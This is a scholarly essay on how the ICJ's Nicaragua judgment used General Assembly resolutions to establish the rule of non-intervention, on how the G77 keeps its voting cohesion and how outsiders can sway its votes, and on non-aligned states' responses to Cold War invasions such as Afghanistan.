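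The judges began with the ban on force. They held that a court may infer opinio juris, "with all due caution", from states' attitudes towards Assembly resolutions, especially resolution 2625. In their view, states that consented to that resolution had accepted its rules as valid in their own right. This ruled out an argument the United States could have made, that by supporting the resolution it had only repeated its promises under the UN Charter, which the reservation kept out of the case.

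The UN Charter does not spell out non-intervention between states, so the judges could not infer it from support for the Charter alone. They described it as a corollary of sovereign equality and cited resolution 2625, which they said presents it that way. They also quoted a 1949 case in which Britain had swept mines from Albanian waters to collect evidence and claimed a right to do so. The Court had rejected that claim, partly because a right of intervention would in practice belong only to the most powerful states.

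The United States had stated that resolution 2131 was political and did not formulate law. The judges acknowledged this, but answered that resolution 2625 of 1970 repeated the essentials of 2131 as basic principles of international law, and that the United States had made no similar statement that year. They added that the United States had accepted non-intervention in a protocol of 1936 and in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which thirty-five mostly European governments had signed.

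Silence is not usually strong evidence of consent, but it was stronger here because in 1965 the United States had wanted the Special Committee on Friendly Relations to formulate the law. After the committee produced nearly the same words, the United States could hardly dismiss them as a hurried political gesture.

### Choice and coercion

Resolutions 2131 and 2625 did not define intervention. The International Court of Justice supplied a definition, at least for the case before it, with two requirements:

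- The interference must concern a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system, or its foreign policy.
- It must use coercion on that choice. The judges called coercion "the very essence" of prohibited intervention, and thought it most obvious when a state uses force directly or supports armed groups inside another state.

American support for the contras met both requirements. The judges held that a state intervenes if it tries to coerce another government by supporting an armed group that aims to overthrow it. They therefore did not need to decide whether Washington itself wanted to overthrow the Sandinistas or only to change their policies. Funding the contras was enough to count as intervention but not as a use of force, while arming and training them counted as both. Humanitarian aid was lawful if it went without discrimination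 to everyone in need in Nicaragua, not only to the contras and their dependants.

The United States could not have relied on an invitation from the contras either. The judges said that a government may ask for outside help, but that little would remain of the rule against intervention if its opponents could do the same. They did not settle a question Jamaica had raised in 1965, which was who decides whether the people issuing an invitation may speak for the country. They also did not rule on the old claim that helping an independence movement is not intervention, because they treated decolonisation as outside the case.

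Nicaragua had less success with its complaint that the United States had ended aid to it, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposed a full trade embargo. Its finance minister estimated that the aid decision cost the country more than $36 million a year and the sugar cut $15 million to $18 million. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these economic measures were lawful taken singly, but argued that together they amounted to intervention. The judges disagreed in one sentence and gave no reasons, although Assembly resolutions 2131 and 2625 both name economic measures as a possible means of coercion. Nicaragua did succeed against the embargo, but under a treaty of friendship and commerce that the two countries had signed in 1956 rather than under the resolutions. By 12 votes to 3, the judges found that the embargo, together with attacks on Nicaraguan territory, undermined the purpose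 of that treaty.

### What if states keep breaking the rule?

States kept intervening in one another's affairs while declaring that they must not. The International Court of Justice admitted that violations were "not infrequent", but it required only that states generally follow the rule and treat departures from it as breaches. It also held that when a state appears to break a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception within that rule, its defence confirms the rule, even if the exception does not apply.

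They then asked whether the law had changed because enough states had claimed a right to help a deserving opposition in another country. They found no such claim. American officials had given political reasons for interventions, including a foreign government's ideology or its arms purchases. But the only legal defence the United States had given for its conduct towards Nicaragua was collective self-defence, which means helping another state to resist an armed attack.

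That defence failed. The judges accepted that some arms had reached the Salvadoran guerrillas through Nicaragua until early 1981, but not that the Nicaraguan government was responsible. In any case, they did not regard supplying weapons to rebels as an armed attack. El Salvador did not announce that it was under armed attack, or that it had asked for American help, until August 1984, almost three years after the American operations began. The United States had also never reported its action to the Security Council, which the UN Charter requires of a state acting in self-defence.

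This reasoning makes the rule very hard to disprove, because a government that lies about its intervention strengthens the norm it is violating. But a rule that lapsed after enough violations would be worse for weak states, since it would last only as long as strong states chose to follow it. Even under this reasoning, the law would have begun to change if the United States had openly claimed a right to overthrow hostile governments and other states had agreed.

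The judges' definition of self-defence also had a drawback for weak states. The judges said that a state that arms rebels abroad may well be intervening unlawfully, but that the victim's allies could respond with force only if the interference amounted to an armed attack. A small country whose neighbour was arming its rebels could therefore complain of a breach but might have no right to call in an ally's forces against that neighbour.

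The vote on intervention was 12 to 3, with Judges Shigeru Oda of Japan, Stephen Schwebel of the United States and Jennings dissenting. Jennings (1986), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sir Robert Jennings*, explained that he dissented only over jurisdiction. He had no doubt that non-intervention was an independent rule of custom, older than the treaties in question, and he thought it obvious that the United States had intervened. So at least thirteen of the fifteen judges accepted the rule.

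### Which votes counted

The Court was not the first tribunal to use Assembly resolutions in this way, and it has done so since. The results do not follow the number of votes in favour:

| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | Case | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1514 (1960), independence for colonies | 89–0–9 | Chagos, 2019 | Stated customary law |
| 1653 (1961), ban on nuclear weapons | 55–20–26 | Nuclear Weapons, 1996 | Too divided to prove custom |
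| 1803 (1962), control of natural resources | 87–2–12 | Texaco v. Libya, 1977 | Reflected customary law |
| 2625 (1970), friendly relations | Adopted without a vote | Nicaragua v. United States, 1986 | Evidence of opinio juris |
| 3281 (1974), Charter of Economic Rights and Duties | 120–6–10 | Texaco v. Libya, 1977 | A proposal for new law |

Texaco v. Libya arose after Libya nationalised the assets of two American oil companies in 1973 and 1974. The companies went to arbitration under their contracts, and Libya refused to take part. The arbitrator, the French lawyer René-Jean Dupuy, had to decide whether international law governed the nationalisation or only Libyan law. Resolution 1803 called for "appropriate compensation" under both international law and the nationalising state's law. The later economic charter left compensation to the nationalising state's law.

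Dupuy asked which groups of states had supported each text. Many developing countries had voted for resolution 1803, and so had the United States and most other Western countries, where most of the investors were based. The economic charter had received 33 more votes in favour, but the main capital-exporting countries had opposed it or abstained. Dupuy therefore treated 1803 as the law and the charter as an aspiration. He ordered Libya to honour the contracts, and later in 1977 the companies settled for $152 million worth of Libyan oil.

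In December 1994, the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, a Guyanese judge, notes in July 1996 that the judges agreed almost unanimously to answer, but gave their main reply by a bare majority. They held that an Assembly resolution can be important evidence of custom, depending on its content and the conditions of its adoption, and that a series of resolutions can show a developing belief that a rule is binding. But they found that the Assembly's many resolutions condemning nuclear weapons did not establish a customary ban, because too many states had voted against them or abstained, and several powerful states still based their defence on nuclear deterrence.

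In the Chagos case, the Court gave the fullest legal effect to an Assembly vote against a permanent member of the Security Council. Britain had detached the Chagos Archipelago from its colony of Mauritius in November 1965, less than three years before Mauritian independence, so that the United States could build a military base on Diego Garcia. By 1973 it had removed all the inhabitants. In June 2017 the Assembly voted by 94 to 15, with 65 abstentions, to ask the Court whether Britain had lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius when it granted independence without the islands.

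Britain argued that self-determination had not yet become customary law when it detached the islands. The judges replied that resolution 1514 had already declared the right in 1960. No state had voted against the resolution, and those that abstained, including Britain, had not denied that the right existed. Some had objected only to the speed of change. The resolution also protected colonies from being broken up. In February 2019 the judges advised by 13 to 1 that Britain must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible.

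When the Assembly votes almost unanimously, a strong state's abstention can therefore be used as evidence against it, unless the state says explicitly that it rejects the rule itself. The governments that voted against the 1981 declaration on intervention protected themselves better, since the judges in the Nicaragua case did not rely on that declaration when they explained the duty of non-intervention.

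### Can a majority legislate?

Prosper Weil, a French international lawyer, objected to this method in *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983). He thought lawyers were failing to distinguish law from texts that might one day become law. A state can refuse to sign a treaty, but refusing would do little to protect it if a majority could put the same rules into resolutions, repeat them until they became custom and then apply them to every state.

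The American lawyer Anthony D'Amato criticized the judgment itself in *Trashing Customary International Law* (1987). In his view, custom grows out of what states do when their claims conflict. He accused the Court of working backwards by taking a rule from UN resolutions, treating acceptance of the resolutions as opinio juris, and giving practice hardly any attention. The judgment is open to criticism on its treatment of practice. It states that "established and substantial practice" supports non-intervention, but its discussion of the rule examines only how states defended apparent violations and lists no cases in which they held back because of the rule.

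Jennings raised the related problem that almost every state belongs to the UN, so governments that refrain from using force may only be keeping their promises under the Charter. In that case, their conduct is not evidence of a separate custom. This is a serious problem for the judgment's treatment of force, but it matters less for non-intervention, which the Charter never spelled out as a rule between states and which Jennings regarded as a custom older than the Charter.

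Schwebel (1986), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, argued that Nicaragua had been the aggressor, that its representatives had misled the Court about its support for the Salvadoran guerrillas, and that American pressure was lawful self-defence on El Salvador's behalf. In 1979, before he became a judge, he had argued that governments often vote for a resolution without meaning what it says, and almost never mean that it is law. In his 1996 dissent in the Nuclear Weapons case, he allowed that a resolution could declare existing law if it claimed to, states of every important kind supported it almost unanimously, and it matched their practice.

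American judges were also divided. According to *The Role of United Nations General Assembly Resolutions*, US courts traditionally gave a resolution no authority unless it restated law they could verify elsewhere, but some later treated resolutions as a full source of law.

In *On the Quasi-Legislative Competence of the General Assembly* (1966), the American professor Richard Falk had proposed crediting the Assembly with a limited legislative power. He thought the arrival of the Afro-Asian states required a new account of why international law binds anyone. His proposal has some merit, because traditional custom favoured states with navies, embassies and published legal opinions, which produced most of the recorded practice. Most former colonies had no say in the customs that bound them at independence. In the Assembly, their view of the law was at least on record beside everyone else's.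 This supports Falk's proposal on grounds of fairness, but it does not answer Weil's complaint about consent.

A better answer to Weil is that tribunals have mostly refused to do what he feared. Dupuy declined to treat a resolution as law even though 120 states had voted for it, and the Court did the same with a long series of resolutions on nuclear weapons. In 2018 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on legal questions, concluded that no resolution can create custom by itself, and that a rule in a resolution is custom only if it corresponds to a general practice accepted as law. The United States had accepted non-intervention in treaties with its neighbours since the 1930s, so the majority did not invent the rule applied in 1986. The Assembly added a universal text that the United States had helped to negotiate and could not easily disown. If the United States had opposed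 the 1970 declaration as firmly as it opposed the 1981 one, Nicaragua would have had a much weaker case.

### Judgment without enforcement

The UN Charter obliges states to comply with the Court's judgments in their own cases. If one does not, the other party can go to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures. Nicaragua did so against the United States twice in 1986. On 31 July and again on 28 October, eleven of the fifteen members voted for a draft resolution calling for compliance and three abstained, but the United States vetoed it.

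On 3 November the General Assembly adopted its own call for "full and immediate compliance", by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions. The United States, Israel and El Salvador voted against it. This was also a recommendation, so the United States could ignore it. The Assembly repeated the call in each of the next three years.

The ruling also did not stop American funding for the contras. Two days before it, the House of Representatives had approved $100 million for them, most of it for military aid, and President Ronald Reagan signed the measure that October. The United States had by then withdrawn its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, so another small state could not bring a similar case in the same way. Congress refused further military aid in February 1988, but members were reacting to a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran and to a Central American peace plan, and the judgment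 had little visible influence. The Sandinistas lost the election of February 1990. The new government wanted good relations with Washington and dropped the claim for compensation, and the Court removed the case from its list in September 1991.

Britain also tried to ignore the Chagos opinion, which was advisory. On 22 May 2019 the Assembly voted 116 to 6, with 56 abstentions, to demand that Britain leave the islands within six months. Britain let the deadline pass, but other bodies began to act on the opinion. In 2021 an international maritime tribunal treated Mauritian sovereignty over the islands as settled, and the UN's postal agency stopped recognising the territory's stamps. Britain opened negotiations with Mauritius in November 2022, in which the expelled Chagossians had no seat. In May 2025 it signed a treaty that recognised Mauritian sovereignty and kept the Diego Garcia base under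 British control for at least 99 years, in return for annual payments to Mauritius. British ministers defended the treaty mainly as a way to protect the base from further legal challenges. It could take effect only after both governments had ratified it.

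## What holds a bloc of more than a hundred poor states together?

The judges in The Hague relied on resolutions that hardly any state had opposed, so the new majority could influence the law only if its members voted together. That has never been easy. The G77 now includes China and the Comoros, democracies and absolute monarchies, oil exporters and countries that import all their oil. No treaty obliges members to follow the group's position, and the group cannot fine those that don't. Even so, on average, only about one member in ten departs from it in a recorded vote.

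### Who decides the Group of 77's position?

The G77 has no written procedure for reaching a position. Diplomats from its members' missions to the UN in New York meet, argue over a draft, and treat it as agreed once nobody objects. Consensus has been the official rule since 1979. The chair country runs the meetings and speaks for the group but cannot decide for the other members. The General Assembly negotiates dozens of resolutions a year, so the chair relies on diplomats from other missions who volunteer to handle particular texts.

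Outsiders seldom see these meetings. *The Group of 77 and Global Dialogue* (Baumann, Novoselova and colleagues, 2024) bases its account on 36 interviews with delegates, experts and UN staff. Only 10 were with G77 delegates, while 16 were with delegates from richer countries, so part of the account comes from the people the group negotiates against. Estimates of how many members actively take part in decisions ranged from 10 to just under 30.

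Most of the other members do not have enough staff for the coordination work. A delegate from a small developing country estimated that the regular coordination meetings alone would take half her working week. Many G77 missions have between five and ten staff, while Pakistan has 17, Egypt 22 and Cuba 45. One delegate reportedly complained that he could not argue with colleagues about artificial intelligence because he had no instructions from his capital and no analysis to use.

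The group takes no written comments, hardly ever meets online and circulates no minutes. A mission that cannot spare anyone for a late meeting therefore depends on larger missions to look after its interests and tell it what the group agreed. In the 1970s a working group of 27 members prepared decisions for the rest, but it no longer exists.

This arrangement gives some governments far more influence in the G77 than they have elsewhere. Diplomats from both camps most often named Cuba and Pakistan as examples. India and Brazil could compete with them, but they seem to put more effort into the G20, a club of large economies where they can deal with the great powers directly.

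In early 2023 Cuba, as chair of the Group of 77, asked on the group's behalf for a halt to preparations for a UN summit on reforming international cooperation. It had apparently not consulted most of the members. Many of them agreed that the summit was a distraction from development, but several complained privately to UN officials and Western diplomats about what Cuba had done. Since none objected openly, Cuba's request stood as the position of more than 130 countries.

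### The Coordinating Bureau of the Non-Aligned Movement

NAM has a more elaborate organization. Its members' ambassadors in New York form a Coordinating Bureau, which continues the movement's work between summits. Eight working groups report to the Bureau, and one country leads each group for at least three years. NAM's chair also serves three years, or longer when a summit is delayed. Azerbaijan, for example, held the chair from October 2019 to January 2024.

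A diplomat whose country belongs to both groups told Baumann and colleagues that longer terms make NAM's coordinators more effective, because they know their subjects by the second and third years. A G77 chair serves for only one year. The reporting duty should also make it harder for one government to act on behalf of all members. But the description of the Bureau comes largely from NAM's own documents, which describe how the members intended it to work. A country with six diplomats in New York would struggle to lead a NAM working group for three years, just as it struggles to attend G77 meetings.

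### How often do members break ranks?

The usual measure of the G77's unity is the defection ratio. This is the number of "no" votes and abstentions by members on resolutions the Assembly adopted by vote in a session, divided by the number of chances members had to vote. For example, if 133 members could each vote on 80 resolutions, they would have 10,640 chances to vote, and 1,064 "no" votes and abstentions would give a ratio of 10 per cent.

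That is roughly the average Baumann and colleagues found for the sessions from 2015 to 2023. The average was lower, about 3 per cent, on resolutions the group had sponsored, and neither figure showed a clear trend.

Both figures make the group look more united than it is. The Assembly adopts about 320 resolutions a year, most of them without a vote. Even in 2018–19, the session with the most recorded votes in that period, it voted on only 110. When a draft splits the G77, its sponsors usually weaken or drop it, so the disagreement doesn't appear in the voting record. The ratio also leaves out absent members, some of which stay away on purpose.

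### Shared interests, leadership or exchanged favours

The measure comes from Keisuke Iida's *Third World solidarity* (1988), which examines why the group had become more united in the 1980s. Iida compared three explanations, using voting records and July 1986 interviews at nine developing countries' missions.

One explanation is that the members had shared interests. Most depended on a world economy they could not influence, and their governments were too weak at home to cushion its shocks, so they all wanted international rules that would steady their trade and income. If this explanation is right, members should be united on questions that matter to all of them and become less united as their economies diverge.

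Another possible explanation was leadership, in which a few strong members use aid or pressure to keep the others in line. The oil exporters were obvious candidates for this role in the 1970s, when they had money to give away. But their earnings fell sharply in the first half of the 1980s, while the group was becoming more united, so leadership of this kind is unlikely to be the main explanation.

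The remaining explanation, which Iida called reciprocal coordination, is that members support one another's proposals and expect the same in return. A landlocked state might vote for a text on rising seas, for instance, and later count on the island states' support when it wants help with access to ports. Iida found that the data supported this explanation most consistently. He also thought changes in the developing countries' power could explain part of the trend. In his model, members are more likely to break ranks when they become more powerful, presumably because they need the others less.

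States can exchange favours only if they don't keep strict accounts. A government that demanded an immediate return for every vote would soon have few partners, because most others would have nothing to offer it at the time. One delegate told Baumann and colleagues that her country supported resolutions of little interest to it because it might need the group's support one day.

A vote on international taxation in November 2023 shows how far members will go to support one another. African governments wanted the UN to begin work on a binding tax convention. The G77 had asked only for a stronger UN tax committee, so Nigeria submitted the African draft resolution without going through the group. Singapore raised many of the same objections as the Western governments but voted for the resolution. It passed by 125 votes to 48, with 9 abstentions, and no G77 member voted against it. Two months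 later the group's summit endorsed the result.

Singapore may have been returning a favour, or it may not have wanted to side with the rich countries against Africa. Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania, described the G77 in 1979 as "basically a unity of opposition". A delegate similarly told Baumann and colleagues that the group thrives on crisis. In the period they studied, its defection ratio was lowest in the 2019–20 session, when the Covid-19 pandemic began. This is weak evidence that crisis unites the group, because it also sponsored the most resolutions that session, and members rarely defect on the group's own resolutions.

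### Is there a common ideology?

Some political scientists doubt that G77 members agree on much beyond disliking American leadership. Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten, who developed the standard method of estimating governments' foreign policy preferences from their votes, called the states that opposed the Western order after the Cold War "a motley crew". On this view, many governments vote against the United States because they are undemocratic and dislike liberal international rules.

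Lees (2023), in *The endurance of the G77 in international relations*, tested whether dictatorship explained the pattern, using votes from 1970 to 2015. If it did, the G77's democracies should vote much like other democracies. Lees used regressions to separate the effect of G77 membership from that of illiberal government, and concluded that illiberal government did not fully explain the difference. Brazil, for example, was a democracy in the 1990s and 2000s, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and promoted disarmament, but still voted very differently from the United States.

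Lees attributes the bloc's cohesion to shared ideas about foreign policy that came out of colonial rule and a weak position in the world economy. These ideas combine a strong defence of sovereignty with criticism of an unequal international order. He also found them when he examined which resolutions divided states and how their leaders spoke in the Assembly's annual debate.

It is hard to tell whether governments absorb these ideas from the group or join and stay because they already hold them. Countries that enter the European Union or the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, have usually left the G77, which removes some of the members most likely to disagree. Lees estimated the influence in both directions, and the results were consistent with members having taught one another a common outlook.

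Lees's findings are compatible with Iida's, because Iida asked why members became more united and Lees asked why they vote differently from everyone else. A shared outlook also makes favours easier to exchange, since a government that already thinks sanctions are bullying gives up little by voting with Cuba against them.

### Have rising incomes divided the group?

When the G77 formed, nearly all its members were poor. Some, such as Singapore and Qatar, have since become very rich, but votes from 1965 to 2022 do not show the drift towards the West that one would expect from them. The group was least united in the 1960s, became more united until the 1980s, and has stayed at about that level since, although members' incomes have continued to spread apart. Unity and inequality both rose over the early decades. This does not show that one caused the other, but it does count against the idea that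 inequality was dividing the group.

Richer members have also been slightly more loyal than poorer ones. In about 350,000 votes cast by G77 members over the period, a member whose income per person was one standard deviation above the group's average had about 12 per cent higher odds of voting with the majority, after allowing for its region and type of government. That is roughly the difference between voting with the majority 90 times in 100 and 91 times in 100.

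A likely reason is that richer members have larger missions and do more to write the group's positions, so they are often voting for their own text. Brazil, South Africa, India and China are an exception. Taken together, they have been less likely than other members to vote with the majority, mainly on nuclear weapons and arms control, where China and India have their own nuclear arsenals to protect.

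Three officials from a delegation that had recently chaired the group were much more pessimistic in late 2021 than these figures would suggest. They thought that members' interests were diverging and that consensus was taking longer to reach and producing weaker texts. This is a small sample, but the officials had seen the drafts that never came to a vote.

### What unity costs

*Powerful but dysfunctional* (Baumann and Novoselova, 2026) traces the G77's problems to how it makes decisions. Too few members take part, a handful dominate, and many lack the information to judge what they are agreeing to. A companion article in German, *Die G77 und der schwierige globale Dialog in den UN* (Novoselova and Baumann, 2026), describes the resulting positions. Some are vague because members could agree on nothing stronger, and others are so rigid that the group can hardly negotiate over them. A G77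 negotiator usually has no authority to compromise and must take each new offer back to the group, which may need days to answer.

Trading favours also makes the group's list of demands very long. Each government adds the points it cares about, and the others accept them because they have points of their own to add. The ministers' declaration of 2025 ran to 439 paragraphs. Novoselova and Baumann think the list is too long for the group to pursue any demand with real focus.

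Opposition to sanctions ranks high among the bloc's demands, largely because of Cuba. Some delegates and observers saw this as a distraction caused by a few governments' quarrels with Washington, while others thought sanctions harm development much more widely. Either way, trading favours helps explain why governments that have never faced sanctions keep voting for a strict reading of non-intervention.

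Small members often stay silent to keep the bloc united. A delegate from one small state told Baumann and colleagues that larger members had blocked its proposals on debt relief. The researchers point to China, a major creditor of poor countries, as the member responsible. In another case, a member reportedly reversed its position after China told it to. The pressure that holds the bloc together therefore does not always serve its weakest members.

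Sometimes the group cannot agree at all. In 2022, its draft resolution on women in development no longer included a paragraph about women who face several kinds of discrimination at once. Colombia and other Latin American members wanted to restore it. Among G77 members, 37 voted to restore the paragraph and 60 voted against, but the proposal passed by 90 votes to 62 with Western support.

These drawbacks matter more when the group wants a deal, such as a debt agreement that creditors will carry out, than when it is defending an existing rule. A group that cannot easily change its position is frustrating to negotiate with, but it is also hard to persuade to abandon non-intervention. A small state that feels ignored inside the G77 would probably get even less from a great power by negotiating alone.

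### Can outsiders buy the votes?

Vote buying means using aid, loans or threats to change how a state votes. A delegate from a rich country told Baumann and colleagues that allied governments sometimes agree who will telephone which minister. The caller may then offer a development project, money or export opportunities if the country changes its position in New York. A G77 delegate said such calls had become less effective.

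*Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele, 2008) used data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found strong evidence that American aid made recipients more likely to vote with the United States. Grants without conditions on where to buy goods, and money paid straight into a government's budget, had the most influence, probably because a government can spend them as it likes. Other large Western donors showed no comparable pattern.

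Donors value some votes more than others. The US State Department reports to Congress every year on how other UN members vote and identifies the votes it considers important, so governments have a good idea of where a "no" would hurt them most. Donors value Security Council votes even more, because only fifteen states have one. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent on average while it held an elected seat on the council.

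In December 2017, the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution against American recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital, after President Donald Trump had openly threatened to cut aid to governments that supported it. The resolution passed by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions and 21 members not voting. Egypt and Jordan, two of the largest recipients of American aid, voted for it. Some of the 56 states that abstained or didn't vote would probably have supported it without the threat, but only seven states joined the United States and Israel in voting against it.

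Pressure can also backfire. In Rome, where the UN's food agencies are based, European governments used every diplomatic means they had to win support for condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The African states responded by declaring themselves neutral as a group, so that nobody could pressure them individually.

### How many defectors would it take?

A donor could block a G77 resolution by winning over a minority of the bloc. Of the G77's 134 members, 133 can vote in the Assembly, since Palestine is only an observer there. The table shows how many of them would have to desert the group to defeat a resolution if all 60 other UN members voted against it.

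| What the deserters do | To defeat a two-thirds vote | To defeat a simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "no" | 5 | 37 |
| Abstain or stay away | 14 | 73 |

The numbers differ so much because of how the Assembly counts. It ignores abstentions and absences, so a resolution that needs a two-thirds majority passes if it gets at least twice as many "yes" votes as "no" votes. With 60 against, the G77 needs 120 and has 133, which leaves 13 to spare. Each G77 member that abstains uses up one of the 13, and each that switches to "no" uses up three, because the group loses a supporter and needs two more to outweigh the new opponent. Four switches leave 129 votes to 64, which is just enough, and a fifth defeats the resolution.

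In a simple-majority vote, the group starts with a lead of 73 votes. Each member that abstains reduces the lead by one, each member that switches sides reduces it by two, and a tie defeats the resolution.

At the average defection ratio of 10 per cent, about 13 members would defect. If they all abstained, the group would win a two-thirds vote by the narrowest margin, 120 to 60. If one of them voted "no" instead, it would lose. If the vote needed only a simple majority, the group would win even if all 13 voted "no".

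The bloc is safest on ordinary recommendations, such as most of its economic resolutions, and most exposed on questions that need a two-thirds majority, including the UN budget, the admission of new members and recommendations on peace and security. A rich donor could win over five small governments with tight budgets at little cost.

The example is a worst case, because the 60 outsiders never all vote the same way. Russia co-sponsored the African tax resolution, and only 48 states opposed it. But the numbers of members who don't vote with the group are realistic. Four G77 members abstained on the tax resolution and ten did not vote. Eight of those ten were small island states, and the other two, Afghanistan and Venezuela, had lost their voting rights. Those 14 missing votes would have been just enough to defeat the resolution if it had needed a two-thirds majority and all 60 outsiders had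 voted against it. In 2022, 37 members broke with the group's majority over women's rights, the same number as in the table, and the majority lost that vote.

Opponents may therefore gain more from raising the threshold than from winning over members. The Assembly can decide by a simple majority that a question is important enough to need two thirds. For ten years the United States used this rule to help keep the Communist government in Beijing out of China's seat. In November 1970 the vote was 51 to 49 in favor of seating Beijing, far short of two thirds. In October 1971 the Assembly voted 59 to 55 against requiring two thirds again, and Beijing took the seat.

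## What did the bloc do when a state was invaded during the Cold War?

The new majority easily agreed that states must not invade one another, but found the rule harder to apply when the invader was an arms supplier, a neighbour or a fellow member of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM). The General Assembly voted on six of ten well-known invasions between 1961 and 1989, and each time it passed a resolution that the invader opposed. None of these votes reversed an invasion quickly. NAM's own declarations were milder than the resolutions most of its members voted for at the UN.

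### Ten invasions

The votes in this table are for, against and abstaining. The percentage is the share in favour, counting abstentions as votes.

| Invasion | UN vote | NAM members | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| India in Goa, 1961 | None in the Assembly; Soviet veto in the Security Council | Ceylon and Egypt, both on the Council, sided with India | India kept Goa, and Portugal accepted this in 1974 |
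| United States in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | None in the Assembly; the Council called for a ceasefire | No joint position | American troops left in 1966, after an election |
| Soviet Union and allies in Czechoslovakia, 1968 | None in the Assembly; Soviet veto in the Council | On the Council, Ethiopia and Senegal voted to condemn; Algeria and India abstained | Soviet troops stayed until 1991 |
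| India in East Pakistan, 1971 | 104–11–10 (83%) | Most voted for a ceasefire and withdrawal, India against | Pakistan's army surrendered nine days later, and Bangladesh became independent |
| Indonesia in East Timor, 1975 | 72–10–43 (58%) | Split; India and Malaysia voted with Indonesia | Indonesia annexed the territory in 1976; independence came in 2002 |
| Vietnam in Cambodia, 1978–79 | 91–21–29 (65%) | Most voted for withdrawal | Vietnamese troops left in 1989 |
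| Tanzania in Uganda, 1979 | None | No joint position | Idi Amin's government fell; Tanzanian troops stayed until 1981 |
| Soviet Union in Afghanistan, 1979 | 104–18–18 (74%) | 55 for, 9 against, 17 abstaining | Soviet troops left in 1989 |
| United States and Caribbean allies in Grenada, 1983 | 108–9–27 (75%) | Most voted for withdrawal, Jamaica against | The military government fell; American combat troops left within two months |
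| United States in Panama, 1989 | 75–20–40 (56%) | Many voted for withdrawal, and many abstained | Manuel Noriega surrendered within two weeks, and the new government stayed |

After the Soviet veto over Goa, Western governments did not take the question to the General Assembly. They would probably have lost, since most African and Asian members thought Portugal had no right to be in India. In 1968 the Czechoslovak government, by then under occupation, asked the Security Council to drop the subject, which made it difficult for other states to defend the country.

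### Why most non-aligned states voted against Moscow

In the last week of December 1979, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, killed President Hafizullah Amin and installed Babrak Karmal. Moscow claimed the Afghan government had asked for help. Jamaica had asked in 1965 who may issue such an invitation. Most governments found the question easy to answer in this case, because the troops had killed the head of the government that had supposedly invited them.

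Fifty-two states asked the Security Council to meet about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to the Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Cases of Practice* (2024). The Council debated the invasion from 5 to 9 January 1980. The Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution, and the Council then called an emergency session of the General Assembly, a step that no permanent member can veto.

Ukraine, then a Soviet republic with its own UN seat, objected that the question fell "exclusively within the internal competence" of Afghanistan, whose new government did not want the debate (UN General Assembly, 1980). On this view, the Assembly itself was interfering. South Africa and France had used much the same defence, with as little success.

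On 14 January the UN General Assembly strongly deplored the "armed intervention", appealed to all states to respect Afghanistan's "non-aligned character", and demanded the immediate, unconditional and total withdrawal of foreign troops. Comparing the roll call in *The situation in Afghanistan and its implications for international peace and security* (UN General Assembly, 1980) with the list of governments at NAM's Havana summit four months earlier (UN General Assembly, 1979) shows how NAM members voted. Of the 88 UN members that attended the summit as full NAM members, 55 voted for the resolution, 9 voted against, 17 abstained and 7 did not vote. The nine opponents, including Cuba, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan itself, cast half of all the "no" votes.

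About 30 per cent of these governments broke with the majority, roughly three times the G77's average defection ratio in recent years. But most still voted in favour, and they cast just over half of all the votes in favour.

The invasion of Afghanistan alarmed non-aligned governments more than earlier Soviet invasions had, because Afghanistan was one of them and had taken part in the 1961 Belgrade summit. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had belonged to the Soviet alliance, so a government in Africa could regard those invasions as quarrels within it. Afghanistan belonged to no alliance, and decades of good relations with Moscow had not protected it.

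Cuba had also spent the previous year arguing that the Soviet Union was the movement's natural ally. A non-aligned diplomat told The Christian Science Monitor (*UN vote on Afghanistan*) that many members were still not used to "the treacherousness of a superpower" that had presented itself as their natural ally.

Religion and geography mattered too. Many members also belonged to the Islamic Conference, an organisation of Muslim countries, and Pakistan had Soviet troops on its border. Hours before the vote, India tried to draft a second resolution that would have alluded to American and Chinese meddling in Afghanistan. Pakistan, Bangladesh and others opposed it so strongly that India gave up. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Cuba's delegate, who voted with Moscow, said nothing in defence of the invasion.

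Several of the governments that abstained, including India, Syria and Algeria, bought most of their weapons from the Soviet Union. Jain, an Indian newspaper editor, gave a more principled reason for India's position in the commentary *Non-Aligned Conference*. Jain argued that India could not endorse the intervention, because it had consistently opposed foreign troops in any third world country, but that a quieter approach might keep the war from spreading, even if it did not get the Soviet army out soon.

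### NAM's softer text

NAM took far longer than the Assembly to respond. By March 1980 its members had been arguing in New York for a month, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nonaligned nations divided on response to Soviet Afghan move*. Cuba, which chaired the movement, wanted no mention of Afghanistan because it considered the matter internal. Yugoslavia and the members of ASEAN, a group of non-communist South-East Asian states, wanted to denounce Soviet aggression. India and Algeria were mediating. Kuwait had voted for the Assembly's resolution but did not want NAM to name the Soviet Union.

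The foreign ministers finally agreed on a text about Afghanistan in New Delhi in February 1981. They viewed the situation "with particular concern" and called for a political settlement based on "the withdrawal of foreign troops" and for strict observance of non-intervention and non-interference. They also affirmed the right of Afghan refugees to go home. A minister read out the whole passage while answering questions in the Indian Parliament (*U.S.S.R. withdrawal from Afghanistan*, 1981).

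The ministers' wording was weaker than the Assembly's resolution. They did not deplore the intervention, and they made withdrawal part of a settlement that the parties still had to negotiate. The clause on non-interference could apply to Pakistan and the United States, which were helping the Afghan guerrillas, as easily as to the Soviet Union.

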